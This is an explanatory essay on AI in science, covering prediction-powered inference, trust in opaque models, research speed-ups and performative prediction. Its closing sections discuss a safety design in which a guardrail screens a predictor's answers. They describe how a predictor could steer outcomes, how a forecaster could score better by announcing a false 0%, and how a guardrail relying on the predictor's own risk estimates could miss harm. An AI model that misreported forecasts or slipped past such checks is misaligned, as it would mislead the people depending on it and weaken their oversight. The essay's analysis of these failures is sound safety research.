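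Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the measured cases to correct the predictions. For an average, it has three steps:

1. Average the predictions for the 10,000 unmeasured plots. Say this gives 52.0 tonnes.
2. For each of the 100 measured plots, subtract the prediction from the measurement, then average the differences. Say this gives −2.1 tonnes.
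3. Add the two numbers to get 49.9 tonnes.

The remaining uncertainty has two sources, because both averages come from limited samples. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 9 tonnes and the errors have one of 4, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{4^2}{100}} = \sqrt{0.0081 + 0.16} = 0.41.$$

The measurements have a standard deviation of 10, so the 100 measured plots alone would give a standard error of 1.0. The table compares the methods when the true average is 50 tonnes.

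| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions treated as measurements | 52.0 | 0.09 | 51.8 to 52.2 |
| 100 measurements alone | 50.8 | 1.0 | 48.8 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 49.9 | 0.41 | 49.1 to 50.7 |

Without predictions, the crews would have to measure nearly 600 plots to get a standard error of 0.41. They need fewer plots to estimate the average prediction error than the average amount of wood, because the errors vary less.

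Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 measured plots. Even with unlimited satellite images, the standard error would fall only to 0.40. To halve it to about 0.2, the crews would need to measure about 500 plots, or 2,500 without predictions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning such studies.

Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. If the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 10.4 tonnes, the standard error would be 1.04, slightly higher than without the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the predictions by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 0 ignores them, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Here the best weight is just under a half, which reduces the standard error to 0.92.

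The paper describes this adjustment as "essentially never worse" than either alternative. *No Free Lunch* (2025) qualifies this claim for small samples, where estimating the weight adds noise. When the data are normally distributed and the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, the adjusted method always does worse than measurements alone. If the predictions and outcomes are related, it helps only when the measured sample is large enough.

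### What the correction depends on

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require an accurate model, but it depends on how researchers collected the data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions. The measured and unmeasured cases must come from the same population, with the measured ones chosen at random. The model must have been trained on other data. And the model's inputs must be available for every case.

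If the crews had measured only plots near roads, the tool might be right on average for those plots but three tonnes too high for remote ones. The correction would then be zero, and the estimate would be nearly three tonnes too high. Song and colleagues warn that an estimate from measurements alone is also biased when the choice of which cases to measure is related to their outcomes in a way that the other data don't explain. If the ecologists know how likely each kind of plot was to be measured, they can give more weight to the kinds that the crews visited less often.

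Training the model on the measured plots causes a different problem, a form of data leakage. A model that has largely memorised those 100 plots might have errors there with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, while its predictions elsewhere are still two tonnes too high. The ecologists would make no correction and report a standard error of 0.13. Song and colleagues showed this problem with data on housing prices. Prediction-powered methods gave narrower intervals than measurements alone, but when the researchers reused the training data, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

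Researchers who have no ready-made model can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). They split the measured cases into groups and train several models, each on all but one group, so that every measured case gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Zrnic and Candès found that this gave more precise results than setting aside some of the measured data for training.

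These conditions are hard to meet with AlphaFold because it was trained on many of the measured structures. Biologists would need newly measured structures of randomly chosen human proteins to correct a claim about all human proteins.

### False positives in genetics

Geneticists have run into problems by treating predictions as measurements. In a genome-wide association study, they look for links between a trait and large numbers of genetic variants. Large health databases often lack data on the trait for some participants, so researchers have filled the gaps with machine-learning predictions. According to *From Foundations to Frontiers*, a review of notable bioinformatics papers from 2024, Miao and colleagues found that this can produce many false positives.

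For example, a model might predict diabetes partly from body weight. A genetic variant that affects only weight would then seem to affect diabetes. Miao and colleagues' method, POP-GWAS, estimates each variant's effect on both the predicted and the measured trait, then uses the difference to adjust the result. Among people with a measured diagnosis, the weight variant would be linked to predicted but not actual diabetes, so the correction would remove the false effect. The method needs only summary results for each variant, which makes it easier to apply to existing studies.

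A more recent extension, *FAB-PPI*, lets researchers factor in how good they expect the predictions to be. If a tool has worked well in similar studies, this can make the result more precise. The intervals keep their guarantee even if that expectation is wrong, but they may then be less precise.

All these methods correct averages and other summaries of many cases, but they don't make any single prediction more accurate. For a single plot of land, the ecologists would need something like conformal prediction, which gives a range around each prediction.

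### Can an opaque prediction justify a belief?

Correcting an average doesn't help a biologist who wants to know the shape of one protein. She has to decide whether to believe a particular prediction without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. Anyone with access to a neural network can inspect the numbers inside it, but they generally can't translate them into understandable rules about proteins. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque.

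In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that whether a model's opacity matters depends on how scientists use its predictions. He draws on an old distinction in philosophy between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that the ideas are right. Scientists can use an opaque prediction to come up with an idea without using it as evidence that the idea is right.

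For example, mathematicians working in knot theory suspected a connection between the geometry of certain knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This gave them good reason to think the connection existed. They then found that three of the measurements accounted for most of the network's success, and used those three to write a conjecture. After finding counterexamples to the first version, they revised it and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't use the network, so people can accept the theorem without trusting the network.

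One objection is that the mathematicians partly interpreted the network when they worked out which measurements mattered. Duede replies that they already understood the measurements, and could have found the important ones more slowly by trying different combinations. In any case, the proof doesn't depend on that step.

When scientists treat a prediction as the finding itself, Duede thinks they generally need to understand how the network reached it to justify it. His example is protein structure prediction. He accepts that high accuracy on held-out cases supports the output, but thinks this usually falls short of what most disciplines require.

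In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) set a less demanding standard for computer simulations, which can involve far more steps than any person could check. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On this view, a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following every step.

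Durán and Formanek add that scientists need reasons to think the process is reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement between models built in substantially different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider fairly weak by itself

They think much of their argument also applies to other uses of computers. But a neural network that learned from examples has no equations for programmers to check it against. Agreement between networks is also weak evidence if they all learned from the same data. The main reason to trust a network is therefore how well its past predictions have matched measurements.

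A tool's track record is informative only about similar cases, so a forecaster has better grounds for believing tomorrow's temperature forecast than a chemist has for believing a prediction about a new family of compounds. Opacity can't be the reason for this difference, because neither can explain how their tool works. Durán and Formanek's position seems right for the forecaster, but Duede's concern has more force for the chemist, because an explanation of the prediction might show her whether it depends on something that doesn't hold for the new compounds.

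Prediction-powered inference doesn't fit neatly into Duede's division. The predictions are part of the evidence for the final result, but the random sample and the mathematics justify it. The ecologists can defend their estimate of 49.9 tonnes without knowing why the network predicts a lot of wood in a particular plot.

### Over-reliance and illusions of understanding

Scientists can easily trust a tool more than its record justifies. A biologist might check 20 predictions, find them all right, and stop checking. If the tool is wrong one time in ten and its errors are independent, it has a 12% chance of passing that test.

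A less obvious danger is that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do, as Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions* describes three forms of the problem.

The illusion of depth is believing that one understands something because a tool can predict it. A biologist who can get a predicted structure for any protein may feel she understands folding, but be unable to explain why a mutation changes the shape. The illusion of breadth is thinking that the questions a tool can help with are all the questions worth asking. A psychologist who replaces survey participants with a language model can study only behaviour the model can imitate, and may gradually forget about the rest. This could also narrow the range of topics a whole field studies.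 The illusion of objectivity is believing that a tool is neutral, even though its training data reflect what people chose to measure and publish.

Messeri and Crockett based their argument on about 100 papers, books and other works, according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. Their argument plausibly explains how scientists could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The harm also depends on what the prediction is for. A forecaster deciding whether to issue a storm warning mainly needs an accurate forecast, but someone trying to explain why storms form could mistake an accurate forecast for an explanation. The knot theorists had some protection from this mistake because they had to prove their theorem.

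### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a result that relies on predictions only if the paper describes where the predictions came from and how the researchers checked them. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist for studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which range from the study's goals to its limitations. They expect the checklist to be less useful when a result is easy to verify directly, for example by testing a new drug's properties in a laboratory.

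The checklist includes sharing code and data at publication, because promises to share them later are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request. For 93% of the papers, they didn't. Checklists may increase sharing. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data. The next year, the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended sharing but didn't require it, and the figure rose to over 75%, though other things may also have changed.

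For a paper that uses predictions as data, the most important items from the checklist and from the conditions for prediction-powered inference are:

- the population that the claim is about, and why the data represent it
- the exact model and version, what it was trained on, and whether that included any of the measured cases
- how many cases the researchers measured, how many they only predicted, and how they chose which to measure
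- the size and direction of the model's errors on the measured cases, with their uncertainty, and a comparison with a suitable baseline
- the result from the measurements alone, next to the result that uses predictions
- the situations in which the authors don't expect the finding to hold

Comparing the two results can reveal a problem with the sample. In the forest example, they differ by 0.9 tonnes, which is the difference between the average predictions for the measured and unmeasured plots. Random selection would often produce a gap of that size. A gap of four tonnes, more than four standard errors, would suggest that the crews hadn't chosen their plots at random.

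## Has AI made research as a whole faster, and who gains?

An accurate prediction may not shorten a project much, even when researchers use it correctly. Suppose a drug project takes ten years, and the search for a candidate takes 18 months of that, or 15%. A tool that halves the search saves nine months. Even a tool that makes the search instant saves only 18 months, leaving eight and a half years of work.

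### The steps that AI doesn't speed up

If a step takes up a share $p$ of a project's time and a tool makes that step $s$ times faster, the speed-up for the whole project is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a step takes 15% of a project's time ($p = 0.15$), halving that time makes the whole project 8% faster, and eliminating the step makes it 18% faster.

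In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) builds an economic model around the same idea. In the model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research. Earlier estimates suggest that in the median field, tasks combine roughly as they do in Amdahl's law. Those estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not apply exactly to machines.

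Machines, buildings and materials account for about a third of research spending. Jones calculates that if all of these became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5. The laboratory gains another factor of 1.5 by moving the money it has saved to the remaining tasks. That second gain isn't always available, because a trial that has to follow patients for two years takes two years whatever its budget. If AI replaces only half of the non-labour inputs, and the telescopes and centrifuges stay as they are, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

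AI can also take over work that people do now, which could bring much larger gains. In one of Jones's examples, an infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of human research tasks would make progress up to four times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, progress could be up to 225 times as fast.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In Jones's model, this tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent the AI is. Jones thinks very large gains are possible in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but expects smaller ones in drug development, where experiments are a large part of the work.

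### Better tests or more candidates?

Prediction can prevent later failures by improving early choices, an important benefit that Amdahl's law leaves out. If better selection raises the share of drugs that succeed in human trials from one in ten to one in five, a company pays for five sets of trials per successful drug instead of ten, even though no trial runs any faster.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that this kind of improvement is usually worth more than testing extra candidates. They wanted to explain why the cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while laboratory methods became much faster and cheaper. Their model works as follows:

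1. Each candidate has a true quality $R$, which determines whether it would succeed in people. It also has a score $Y$ on an early test, for example in cells or animals.
2. The two are correlated. The correlation is the test's predictive validity. At 1 the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 it says nothing about which ones would succeed.
3. The company keeps only the candidates that score above a threshold $y_t$. If it can test more candidates, it can set a higher threshold.
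4. A kept candidate succeeds if its true quality is above a second threshold, $r_t$.

The share of kept candidates that would succeed is then

$$\frac{P(Y \ge y_t \text{ and } R \ge r_t)}{P(Y \ge y_t)}.$$

The table applies the model to a case where one candidate in 100 would succeed, with quality and test scores following normal distributions.

| Correlation between test and human outcome | Success rate if the company keeps the top 1 in 1,000 | Success rate if it keeps the top 1 in 10,000 |
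|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

With a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 14% to 21%. Improving the correlation to 0.5 instead, with no extra tests, raises it to 23%. With a correlation of 0.1, the extra tests barely help. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates.

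Companies can easily see when a test has become ten times cheaper, but they can rarely see when its correlation with human outcomes has risen by 0.1, because measuring this would take human results for many candidates, including the ones they rejected. A company could therefore easily invest in speed and lose some validity without noticing.

AI has the same problem. A model trained to predict the result of an animal test can make that test almost free, but if the animals respond differently from people, the model will learn the animals' response. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can lower the success rate if its results mostly match the first test's and poorly predict the human outcome. A tool that predicted human toxicity better than animal tests do would be far more valuable, but it would probably need human data, which are scarce and expensive.

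Scannell and Bosley's explanation for rising costs is more speculative. They suggest that the most valid tests led to good treatments, after which companies moved on to diseases with worse tests. Their model shows that a small decline in validity could have cancelled out large gains in speed, but it doesn't show that this happened.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Human trials are the best place to look for an improvement in validity. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. This was well above the usual industry rate. In phase 2, where researchers first look seriously for a benefit to patients, about 40% had succeeded, close to the usual rate.

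Only ten molecules had completed phase 2, so the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly range from about 15% to 70%. The sample also depends on which molecules count as AI-discovered, and companies have a reason to apply that label generously when a drug is doing well. Some of the molecules act on targets that other drugs had already shown to be safe, so a high phase 1 success rate might reflect cautious choices of target as well as better predictions.

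Rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a more ambitious example because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients published in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. But each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, so a larger and longer one would have to confirm the benefit.

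The most advanced results of 2026 are for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda acquired for $4 billion. Two phase 3 trials tested it in a total of 1,801 participants, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026). Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on zasocitinib had improved by at least 90% on the standard severity scale, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo and about 16% on apremilast, an existing pill. In June, zasocitinib also beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which acts on the same protein, according to Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration should decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

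The trials are strong evidence that zasocitinib works, but much weaker evidence about AI. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the drug with the software company Schrödinger, whose methods rely heavily on simulating the physics of how molecules bind, so not everyone would call it an AI-discovered drug. The protein it acts on was also a known drug target. The trials support the claim that computation can help design a better molecule for such a target, but they don't show how long the project would have taken without computation, because there was no comparison project.

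### Do scientists who use AI discover more?

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that applied AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Most of the period they covered, from 1980 to 2025, came before chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI went on to lead a research project 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't.

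The gap in output between scientists who use AI and those who don't doesn't prove that AI triples a scientist's output. Well-funded and ambitious scientists may be more likely both to try AI and to publish a lot. Part of the gap could also arise because people who write more papers have more chances to use AI in one. If 1% of papers used AI at random, someone with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of having at least one that did, compared with 5% for someone with five papers. Prolific scientists would then be more likely to be counted as AI users even if AI didn't help them publish more. Hao and colleagues found that the gap remained when they compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

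They also measured the range of topics. A program placed each paper at a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and they calculated how widely samples of papers spread out. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers. AI was used most in areas with plenty of data, as AlphaFold and weather forecasting would suggest.

AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, but they were only 0.75% of all papers, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole. The finding suggests that if most scientists chose topics the way those using AI do, fields with large archives might attract even more work, and questions with few measurements might be neglected. However, the papers that cite a given AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that cite a given non-AI paper.

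Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied a different use of AI, helping scientists write. They searched 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three online archives for word patterns typical of language models. After a scientist's first paper with these patterns, their output rose by 36%, 53% or 60%, depending on the archive, relative to that of similar scientists.

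Scientists who write in a second language seem to have gained most. The increase was between 43% and 89%, depending on the archive, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24% and 46% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. A biologist who used to spend weeks writing a manuscript in English may now be able to spend that time in the laboratory, which would be a benefit even if her predictions were no better.

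The comparison follows the same scientists over time, so it accounts for lasting differences between them better than a simple comparison of users and non-users would. But the researchers could date adoption only by a paper that showed signs of it. Someone who has just finished several projects might start using a language model to write them all up, and the model would then appear to have caused a burst of work that was coming anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't identified cause and effect. Their data also end in June 2024, before much more capable models arrived.

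More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to pass peer review if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Polished prose used to give editors a rough idea of how much care had gone into the research, but it is now a poor guide, just as they have more papers to judge.

### A randomised trial with novices

Random assignment avoids most of these problems because it makes the two groups similar on average. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet only or the internet plus leading language models. Participants worked alone on a series of biological procedures over eight weeks. The researchers were concerned about misuse, since help from the models might also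 teach dangerous skills.

The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without them. In growing cells, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the group without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

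The models could give participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and materials for a task that required choosing DNA fragments. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe.

The trial gives good evidence about cause, but its results apply to beginners doing practical work with AI models from mid-2025. An experienced scientist could spot a wrong DNA sequence and might need help with different things, such as deciding which experiment to do. Only nine people finished the core series, so the trial could also have missed a fairly large effect.

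### The materials study that MIT disowned

A paper that for a few months seemed to offer much stronger evidence, from inside a company, used data that MIT says cannot be trusted. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT economics doctoral student, posted it in November 2024. It described a firm with more than 1,000 researchers that had supposedly introduced an AI tool for finding materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

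The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, took their concerns to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Because of student privacy rules, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) doesn't include the review's findings. The preprint archive later removed the paper, according to an editor's note in The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

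The paper's data are unreliable, so its figures are unusable, even in averages of several studies, and they are no evidence for or against AI helping materials scientists. Its withdrawal removes what had looked like the most direct measurement of AI's effect on discovery in a working laboratory, and other authors' forecasts may still depend on that measurement.

### Could AI slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) take seriously the possibility that AI could slow research. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox: the numbers of papers and researchers have grown enormously, while several studies suggest that major advances haven't grown as fast. Universities reward people for publishing a lot, so AI could widen this gap if it makes papers easier to produce and those rewards stay the same.

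More papers could mean slower progress. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, of which 1,000 are valuable, and AI raises the total to 15,000 but the number of valuable papers only to 1,050. A scientist choosing papers at random used to read ten for every valuable one and now has to read more than 14. If her reading time stays the same, she will find fewer useful results.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect more errors, because AI tools let people apply methods they don't fully understand. Their list of papers affected by data leakage shows this is already a problem.

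One reply is that the paradox appeared before scientists used AI widely, so it can't show that AI is the cause. Measures of scientific progress are also disputed. AI might also help with the reading. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who wrote with language models cited newer and less famous work, and were 12% more likely to cite books. If a search tool can find the 1,050 valuable papers, the total of 15,000 matters less.

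Another reply is that it is too early to tell. Blekhman compares AI with computers, which spread through the economy for years before economists could see much effect on productivity. The comparison is a reason not to expect quick results, but it also suggests that the lack of a visible effect today is weak evidence about the next 20 years.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument seems most convincing for tools that make papers easier to write. It is weaker for tools that make results easier to obtain, since AlphaFold was followed by more research on proteins that had lacked a structure. The benefit of these tools still depends on people checking the results, and journals and funders pay for far less checking than publishing.

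### Who pays, and who can use the tools?

Public funders and universities paid for most of the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from and for much of the world's weather data. The public has therefore invested in these tools and has some claim to a share of the benefits.

The gains from AlphaFold 2 are clearly shared, because Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute publish its predicted structures, which anyone, including companies, can download free of charge. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, is more restricted. Google DeepMind released the code in 2024, but academics have to apply for the trained model and can't use it commercially. IsoDDE, the newer system from Isomorphic Labs, is entirely proprietary.

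A company that spends heavily on a model needs a way to earn the money back, and a useful private tool can still lead to medicines that help the public. But restrictions make a tool harder to trust, because scientists can't test a model they have no access to. Outside scientists were able to change AlphaFold 3's test proteins and discover that its predictions often didn't reflect the chemistry. Open alternatives reduce the problem. Chai-1, which companies can use freely, did about as well as AlphaFold 3 in the large test on Mac1.

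Takeda expects annual sales of its psoriasis drug zasocitinib to peak at $3 billion to $6 billion. Patients will gain if it works better than their existing options and they can afford it. But psoriasis already has several effective treatments, so zasocitinib may benefit patients less than a first good drug for a neglected disease would, even if that drug earned far less.

LawZero is trying to build a general predictor outside this commercial system. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he founded it as a nonprofit "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". It started with $40 million from philanthropic donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

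Because LawZero's guardrail comes first, laboratories may have to wait longer for a research tool. LawZero's nonprofit status also doesn't determine who will be able to use the tool. Bengio didn't say in his launch statement whether LawZero will publish the trained model, charge for access or give priority to particular fields. If training the full system costs far more than $40 million, whoever provides the rest of the money may want a say in those decisions.

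Governments could pay instead, and some have begun large programmes. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine federal scientific data with supercomputers, train models for science and build agents that test hypotheses. That same month, the European Commission launched a pilot called RAISE to pool data, computing power and funding for AI in science.

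The findings on narrower topics suggest that public money could pay for measurements in fields that lack an archive. Companies often won't, because they have little reason to spend ten years measuring something for everyone else to use. Scannell and Bosley's model suggests that public money could also pay for studies that compare early tests with what later happens in patients, including for drugs that failed. A company that publishes its failures also helps its competitors, but without those results nobody can tell whether a new predictor is better than the test it replaces.

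## Could a predictor without goals still mislead or cause harm?

A prediction can change the outcome it describes, which computer scientists call performative prediction. This can cause harm even if the predictor has no goals. Suppose a funding agency asks a predictor whether a new approach to treating a disease will produce a drug within ten years. The predictor gives it a 10% chance, so the agency funds other work. The best researchers leave the field, and no drug appears. The forecast looks accurate in hindsight, but the approach may have failed only because the agency believed the forecast.

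### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the agency cuts funding whenever the forecast is below 50%, and the approach then has a 10% chance of success. If the forecast is 50% or higher, the agency funds the research, and the chance is 90%. A forecast of 30% would be too high, and 60% would be too low. But forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-consistent, meaning that each matches the real chance after the agency acts on it.

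Calibration checks can't show which of the two is better. If the agency considers 100 such projects, about ten will succeed with a predictor that always forecasts 10%, and about 90 will succeed with one that always forecasts 90%. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.09, but the first leads to about 80 fewer successful projects.

Sometimes no forecast can remain accurate once people respond to it. Suppose a forecast below 50% prompts a rescue effort that raises the chance of success to 90%, while a forecast of 50% or more makes everyone complacent and lowers it to 10%. Any forecast will then be off by at least 40 percentage points.

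Strictly proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. Suppose a project's chance of success is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely announces 0% lowers the project's chance of success to 20% and gets a better expected score, 0.20. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper rule has this problem in some situations, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists.

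The paper also finds that several other ways of learning lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or close to it. One is to fit each new forecast to the results that followed the previous one. In the last example, a forecaster who started at 0% would move to 20%, then 32%, then 39%, and approach 50%. But with the funding agency, a field's future could depend on an arbitrary first guess. Starting at 30% would lead to a forecast of 10%, and starting at 60% would lead to 90%.

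### Choosing which answer to release

The Scientist AI design has two remedies. Bengio and colleagues would first train the predictor to answer questions such as "If the system released the answer 10%, how likely would the project be to succeed?" This is different from asking how projects with a 10% forecast usually do. Those projects may have had problems already, whereas releasing an answer can only change what happens afterwards. The system can then look for an answer $q$ that satisfies

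$$q = P(\text{success} \mid \text{the system releases } q).$$

If several answers are self-consistent, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no answer is self-consistent, the code can release the one that comes closest. In the rescue example, even the closest answer would be off by 40 points, so releasing nothing would probably be better.

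These rules make the choice visible but not neutral. Somebody still has to decide whether the agency should hear 10% or 90%, and a rule about harm won't settle this if the designers were only thinking of disasters. For funding decisions, it is often simpler to ask for a forecast under each decision, because "10% without the money and 90% with it" is more useful to the agency than either number alone.

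An accurate predictor could also steer events by choosing between self-consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where any probability between 25% and 75% that the predictor gives for an upward move becomes the actual probability. If the predictor gives 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10, its forecasts will be right at every step, and the number will hover around 10.

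Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. In the example, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat up and down as mirror images, so it can't pull the number towards 10 without pulling it equally towards −10. It could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. This is an acknowledged limitation.

### The guardrail

Even if training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, it could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The first protection is a guardrail that checks each answer before releasing it. The designers specify a harmful event, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely that event is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm by more than a set amount.

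Suppose the odds of harm are 1 to 1,000 if the system doesn't answer and 2 to 1,000 if it does. A guardrail that allows an increase of up to 10% would withhold the answer. But small increases can add up. If 100 answers each raise the odds by 1%, the guardrail releases them all, and together they make the odds 2.7 times as high. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the total risk added by all the released answers. They call a predictor dangerous if it would exceed this limit even with the guardrail in place.

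The guardrail gets its risk estimates from the same predictor it is checking. If the predictor underestimates the harm, the guardrail will let the answer through.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The 2026 safety argument has three steps:

1. Serious harm would require many errors that fit together. The predictor would have to underestimate the risk again and again, in ways that kept the same harmful plan going.
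2. Very few of the possible predictors make errors in such a pattern.
3. Training has no direct reason to favour those few, because it never rewards a predictor for its effects.

The paper illustrates the second step with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To make 100 healthy users seriously ill, the chatbot might need to influence each over 100 turns of conversation, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

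Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The number of *independent* errors that a harm requires matters much more than the total, because a single misconception could cause all 10,000 errors. If a predictor had learned that flattery is harmless, for example, it might approve every turn. The share of dangerous predictors would then be at least the share with that misconception, which could easily be one in 1,000.

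### The bound

The argument leads to a formula:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Training is meant to reduce a predictor's loss, which here measures how far its answers are from the posterior. The analysis divides all possible predictors into bands with similar losses. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

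Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training can multiply this share by up to 1,000. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The bound would also be 1 if training could multiply the share by only 1,000 but the initial share were one in 1,000, as it might be with the flattery misconception.

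The bands are there because accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks, so training has to increase their share enormously. The bound concerns whether training favours dangerous predictors over others that are about equally accurate.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. Showing that the two numbers are small is harder than proving this bound.

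| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| If training enriches the dangerous share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, the bound holds | Proved |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small | Argued informally |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small | Argued informally, but not established for any specific harm |
| Even the exact posterior, behind the guardrail, would add little risk | Assumed |

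In practice, researchers cannot calculate either number directly. They could train many networks and search for dangerous ones, and finding many in one band would refute the claim that they are rare. Finding none would be much less informative, because if one network in a million is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 will contain none 99.9% of the time.

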